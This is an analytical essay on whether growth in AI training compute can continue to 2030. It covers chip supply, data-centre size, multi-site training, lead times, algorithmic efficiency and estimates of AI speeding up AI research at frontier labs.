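| Forecast | Largest run by 2030 | Power it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 6 GW |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | growth of about 4 times a year continues | 1–5 GW |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | about 10²⁹ FLOP | about 10 GW |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) | 2 × 10²⁹ on trend, 2 × 10³⁰ possible | 4–16 GW |

According to all four forecasts, the trend can continue until about 2030. The clearest change is that the power estimate roughly tripled between the two editions of the safety report, an international review of research on AI risks. The 2026 edition still describes training runs on the scale of 10 gigawatts as achievable.

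The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a training run using 100,000 times GPT-4's compute is possible by 2030, about twice the 2024 study's median estimate of what chip supply would allow. It isn't a fully independent check on the study, since both estimate that one company holds 10 to 40% of the world's data centre AI chips. The report's conclusion also depends on continued investment, which looked less certain by late 2026.

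### How long can the labs outgrow the industry?

Frontier AI labs' compute has been growing faster than the world's. This can continue only until the labs use most of the chips, as Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2026. Josh You estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta also have frontier labs, but much of their compute goes to cloud customers and to recommending posts and advertisements.

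In September, Epoch AI published estimates for all five labs. The last column shows each estimate divided by the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the time.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | 7% |
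| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million | 4% |

The five labs had about 38% between them. If chips took six months to install rather than three, only about 12 million were running, and the labs' share was about half.

In You's example, two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, start out using 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year (4 ÷ 3). It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

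Supply now seems to be growing more slowly than in that example. If it grows 2.5 times a year, the labs' share grows 1.6 times (4 ÷ 2.5):

| End of year | World grows 3 times | World grows 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 32% |
| 2027 | 36% | 51% |
| 2028 | 47% | 82% |
| 2029 | 63% | more than all of it |
| 2030 | 84% | |

This modest change in supply growth brings the limit forward by about two years, to 2028 or 2029. The labs would probably slow down before then, because other users would pay to keep some of the chips. Google and Meta are also unlikely to hand over all of theirs to competitors.

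After that, the labs could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. You calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. With chips getting 30% more cost-effective each year, spending would have to triple annually (4 ÷ 1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029, or 8% of today's world output.

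Training runs could still grow faster than the labs' total compute for a while. A run the size of Grok 4's, spread over 100 days, would have used only 4% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025. A lab whose total compute grows 2.5 times a year can make its largest run grow 4 times a year by multiplying that run's share of compute by 1.6 each year. That would raise the share from 4% to 26% in four years, leaving a smaller share for inference and smaller experiments.

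### Can one site hold the run?

The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, according to a June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. The trend is fitted to only ten record-holders, and each estimate is uncertain. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data 1,000 times, most growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

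| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Possible run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | 2.0 million | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

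Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several bigger ones are due. Hyperion would then bring the record roughly back to its trend. In January 2028, Hyperion could support a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the size the largest run would reach if growth continued at 4 times a year. It could nearly support the run implied by growth of 5 times a year.

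If the computing power of the largest single site kept growing 3.3-fold a year after Hyperion, it would reach 29 million H100-equivalents by autumn 2029. At 2.3-fold a year, it would reach that level in mid-2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates from the number of chips instead, and projects that the largest system in 2030 will have 2 million, between 1 and 27% of a year's production. To complete the training run in 100 days, each of those chips would need to match about 14 H100s. A Blackwell chip matches 2.5 H100s, so performance per chip would have to grow about 42% a year from 2025.

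Such a site would probably draw 7 to 10 gigawatts, more than the 1 to 5 gigawatts that the 2024 study expected at one campus, so labs may have to split the run between sites.

### Training across several sites

To train one model at several sites, a lab puts a copy at each site and splits every batch of training data between them. After each batch, the sites must exchange the adjustments they have calculated to keep the copies identical. The links between sites are much slower than those inside a data centre.

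Epoch AI considered a fibre loop of 11,000 km connecting the main US data centre hubs. Light takes 55 milliseconds to go round it, and each exchange needs two trips, so the delay is at least 0.11 seconds. Sending the adjustments takes further time:

exchange time = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ link speed + 0.11 seconds

For the model with 41 trillion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, the results depend heavily on the link:

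| Link between sites | Time per exchange | 14 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 51 terabits/s (one large network switch) | 13 seconds | nearly 6 years |
| 4,000 terabits/s | 0.27 seconds | 43 days |
| 20,000 terabits/s | 0.14 seconds | 23 days |

The study expected link speeds in the range of the last two rows to be achievable by 2030. These would be fast enough for a 100-day run if the chips could keep calculating during most of the exchanges. The fibre should also be affordable. An Atlantic cable with a capacity of 200 terabits a second cost $165 million, so 20 of them would provide the middle row's speed for about $3.3 billion, compared with the roughly $200 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the chips and other hardware.

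Google trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres, and Epoch AI reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 were trained across multiple clusters, though some of these clusters may have been close together. In June 2026, Epoch AI described training across separate campuses as uncommon and said developers had demonstrated it only below the frontier.

Newer training methods may make it easier to train a model across distant sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Sites can generate these attempts separately, so they can exchange data less often than when they process every batch together.

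### Do bigger projects take longer?

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that growth would slow because larger projects take longer. A lab can rent a few hundred GPUs almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. On average, each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it.

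Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars before they see returns on the last hundred billion. If they wait for returns at each step, longer projects also delay the decision to start the next one. OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute in 2025 and, at the growth rate of the time, would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. According to this argument, waiting for returns would delay that to about 2035. The increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than a hundredfold, so the five-year delay depends on delays at each step adding up.

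OpenAI and Anthropic haven't slowed down yet. The argument assumed, based on OpenAI's spending, that the company's compute stock was growing 2.2-fold a year in dollars. By late 2026 that spending was growing about threefold a year, and Anthropic's about fourfold. Meta's Hyperion also seems to be ahead of schedule. The date given in the 2025 article was late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 the projection was January 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages of construction.

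The labs have avoided some of the delay by renting chips that others had already installed, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. As their share of the world's compute rises, fewer such chips will be left to rent. By around 2028 they would mostly have to wait for new data centres and factories, so long lead times could start to matter then. Epoch AI also expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for only one or two more years, while labs moved a larger share of their compute into training.

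Some projects can go faster than usual. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have all the money. According to the article, the effect might be half as large as its main estimate, but faster construction probably won't remove it.

### Competition from paying users

The 2024 study's assumption that 80% of a lab's chips would be available for training was based on a lab that uses as much compute to serve each model as to train it, and whose training compute grows fourfold a year. Serving last year's model would then take about a quarter of the compute needed to train this year's, leaving 80% of the total for training. This holds if demand per model stays in proportion to training compute, but token use has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for inference capacity.

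Epoch AI doesn't expect inference to hold back training, because a better-trained model can often do the same work with less inference. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training cuts the inference needed by a factor of ten, the lab can get the same results with 10 units of each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. Spending on training and inference should therefore stay fairly close.

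This is a good reason to expect labs to keep training large models, but it doesn't free up chips during a shortage, because the savings come only after the new model is ready and customers need the old one until then. At Patel's estimate of $1.40 an hour for an H100, using 29 million of them for 100 days would cost about $97 billion. If chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year, the cost falls to about $34 billion by the start of 2030. A lab with customers waiting would also lose the profit it could have made selling that compute.

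If OpenAI keeps its present share of the world's compute and supply grows 2.5 times a year, it will have about 68 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2030. A 100-day run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 43% of them, which would just fit within the half of its compute that OpenAI now uses for research and development. On the slower supply path, OpenAI would have 33 million, and the same run would use 89% of them. It would then have to get a larger share of the world's chips, train for closer to nine months, or do a smaller run.

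## What would slower growth in compute do to AI progress?

Better algorithms let a lab train an equally capable model with less computation. Forecasters combine hardware and algorithms in one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If this year's methods are three times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP achieves as much as a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have with last year's methods. Annual growth in effective compute is therefore growth in physical compute multiplied by growth in efficiency. If physical compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold and doubles every 3.3 months. If growth in physical compute slows to 2-fold a year while efficiency keeps its pace, effective compute grows 6-fold and doubles every 4.6 months. Its doubling time is then only about 40% longer, even though physical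 compute takes twice as long to double.

Forecasters then have to link effective compute to what a model can do. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, estimates how much effective compute is needed to build an AI so useful that a lab would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It first based the estimate on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Because nobody knows what task length would be enough, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, also used AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

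### How fast do algorithms improve?

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Their data covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text, so the estimate leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year. They compared models of different sizes built with the same methods to measure how much compute alone helps, then inferred the contribution of algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to algorithms. If that's right, algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as training compute, by a factor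 of 4 to 5 a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimates in two more direct ways. It looks for models that match an earlier model's scores with less compute, and it measures how much scores rise among models trained with similar amounts of compute. The first method can overstate progress at the frontier, because developers who are catching up can train on the output of stronger models.

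The effect of a slowdown depends only modestly on the exact rate of efficiency growth. If efficiency grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, the same drop in the growth of physical compute would lengthen the doubling time by 30% instead of 40%. Whether efficiency would keep improving fairly quickly once compute growth slowed matters more.

### Does algorithmic progress need more compute?

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the only thing limiting progress:

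$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The constant *λ* is the payoff from more experiments, and *β* reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. So if experimental compute takes twice as long to double, efficiency will too, after a delay of months.

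| Case | Physical compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 3.3 months |
| Efficiency doesn't depend on compute | 2 times | 3 times | 6 times | 4.6 months |
| Efficiency slows in proportion | 2 times | 1.7 times | 3.5 times | 6.7 months |

In the last case, progress runs at half its old speed. Growth in the world's supply of AI compute could slow by about as much, since the supply would take roughly twice as long to double if its growth fell from 2.5 to 1.6 times a year.

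*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow along with compute. Some innovations save little compute in small models but a lot in large ones, so their measured benefit grows as labs build larger models, even if nobody discovers anything new. The paper estimates by extrapolation that two such innovations account for 88% of the efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) between 2017 and 2023. They are the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer that language models use today, and Chinchilla scaling, which better balances model size and training data.

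The 88% figure is extrapolated from small experiments to much larger models, and it covers a period before labs relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Even so, it weakens the case that the "3 times a year" rate would continue regardless of hardware. The first slowdown row in the table is probably too optimistic. The second may be too pessimistic, since it leaves out any gains from researchers choosing better experiments.

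### Forecasts that include a slowdown

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need for it. From 2019 to 2025, the length at which agents succeeded half the time doubled about every seven months. Using their model, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that this growth should slow in proportion to compute:

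future growth in task length = future growth in compute × (past growth in task length ÷ past growth in compute)

They tested part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. The models within each family share methods but used different amounts of training compute. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a straight line relating task length to training compute on logarithmic scales explained 91% of the remaining variation in task length. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families aren't much evidence.

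One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under those projections, agents that complete one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. Agents that complete those tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend.

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress happens at the slower rate. If growth halves two years from now, a milestone that was two years away still arrives on time, one that was four years away takes six, and one that was six years away takes ten.

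Task lengths have since grown faster than this model allows. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. If compute were the only driver, its growth rate would also have doubled. But OpenAI's compute grew about as fast in 2025 as in 2024, roughly threefold each year in gigawatts and fourfold in estimated H100-equivalents. Some of the acceleration may come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Epoch AI found that they improved 2 to 3 times as fast as other models on three of four measures, with no acceleration on the fourth.

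The essay suggests that the faster pace could be temporary. It also explains why some people at AI labs have expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) either soon or much later. Labs might reach AGI while they are still rapidly adding chips, but keeping up that rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If they haven't reached it by then, growth in compute and AI progress would both slow.

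Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay AI progress, before counting any help from AI in research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for the expected slowdown.

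### Can AI do research on a fixed stock of chips?

AI systems that do AI research could in principle keep progress fast without any new chips. Better algorithms would make these systems more capable and let a lab run more of them on the same hardware, and they could then find still better algorithms. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that this could become a runaway feedback loop.

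The main objection is that AI researchers also need compute for their experiments. Its force depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. In a standard formula, research output from compute *K* and labour *L* is

$F = \left(\gamma K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\gamma)L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$

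where *γ* is the weight on compute. Suppose compute and labour start out equal and have equal weights, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same:

| *σ* | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times |

When *σ* is below 1, output has a ceiling, however many AI researchers the lab runs. At 0.5, the ceiling is 2 times.

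*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the labs bought much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 suggests that compute can replace labour quite easily.

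But frontier models were growing too, so experiments at close to full scale became more expensive even as each operation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of such experiments a lab could run, instead of its raw compute, they estimated *σ* at –0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the paper had to assume that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments a lab could run, which is a particular problem for the second version.

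If *σ* is above 1, an explosion is possible on fixed hardware as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, human researchers alone could have started one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

A value of exactly zero seems too low, since a better researcher can learn more from each experiment. However, Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) points out that the transformer and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of a model for each token) help only at large scale. AI researchers with small experiment budgets might overlook the next such innovation.

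*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other possible bottlenecks besides experiments: the compute needed to run AI researchers, the compute needed to train the next model, and human labour for work that AI can't do. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) simulates AI research with both compute and human labour fixed. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves, which accounts for 45% of the uncertainty.

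The paper also gives an upper limit on what AI labour can add. If AI can do a share *α* of research tasks, research capacity can rise by a factor of at most

$1/(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$

where *σ* now measures how easily one task can replace another. At a *σ* of 0.5, automating half the tasks raises capacity at most 4 times, and automating 90% raises it at most 100 times. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the last few per cent to be stubborn. In his view, people can hand over any task they understand well enough to specify, but the work between those tasks is hard to formalise and will remain a human bottleneck.

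### How much is AI speeding up research now?

In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of an AI lab so far. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On an index of benchmark scores, the speedup was 1.9 times, or 1.4 times when they included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it.

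Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which would show how much the speedup depends on chips.

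A twofold speedup in overall AI progress implies a much larger increase in the work researchers get done. If half of past progress came from algorithms, they must now improve three times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate a 4- to 9-fold increase, or perhaps 10-fold now that the easier ideas are gone. Anthropic's staff informally reported about a 12-fold increase.

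This calculation assumes that experimental compute kept growing at its old rate. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a lab whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He uses a model from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, in which software progress is proportional to

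labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

In this model, ten times as much labour makes software progress 3.5 times as fast. If the lab also doubles its R&D compute, it needs 5.7 times as much labour for the same speedup.

In the example at the start of this section, efficiency would have to grow sixfold a year instead of threefold to cancel out the slowdown in physical compute. Measured in doublings a year, that is about 1.6 times the old rate of progress, less than the two- to threefold speedup Cotra infers. AI research at its present level could therefore make up for a large drop in compute growth if it worked as well with fewer new chips. We don't yet know whether it would, because Anthropic achieved its speedup while its spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year.

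The AI Futures Project based much of its November forecast on METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace a lab's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Most of their simpler methods extend recent trends, such as the share of research tasks that AI performs, and so implicitly assume that the growth in compute behind those trends continues. Their full model represents effective compute directly. For the update, they kept its assumptions and selected the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate.

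A hardware slowdown in 2028 or 2029 would come too late to affect a 2027 arrival, but the assumption about compute becomes much more important if that forecast is two or three years too early. Until recently, forecasters expected less acceleration. In the August 2025 survey *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

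### The best model and the number of users

A slowdown would probably affect customers before it affected the best model, because a lab can protect its research by taking chips away from inference. Suppose a lab splits 100 units of compute evenly between research and inference, and its total grows to 160 units in a year instead of 250. If research still grows 2.5 times, from 50 units to 125, only 35 are left for customers, 30% less than the year before.

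Those customers might still get more done. The cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen at least ninefold a year, so the remaining chips could do about six times as much work at last year's level of performance. But the newest models would be harder to get, because they tend to cost more to run and each copy that a lab uses as a researcher takes up chips that could have served customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* breaks down how the company allocates its compute. If Anthropic keeps publishing these figures, outsiders will be able to see whether research is taking compute away from customers.
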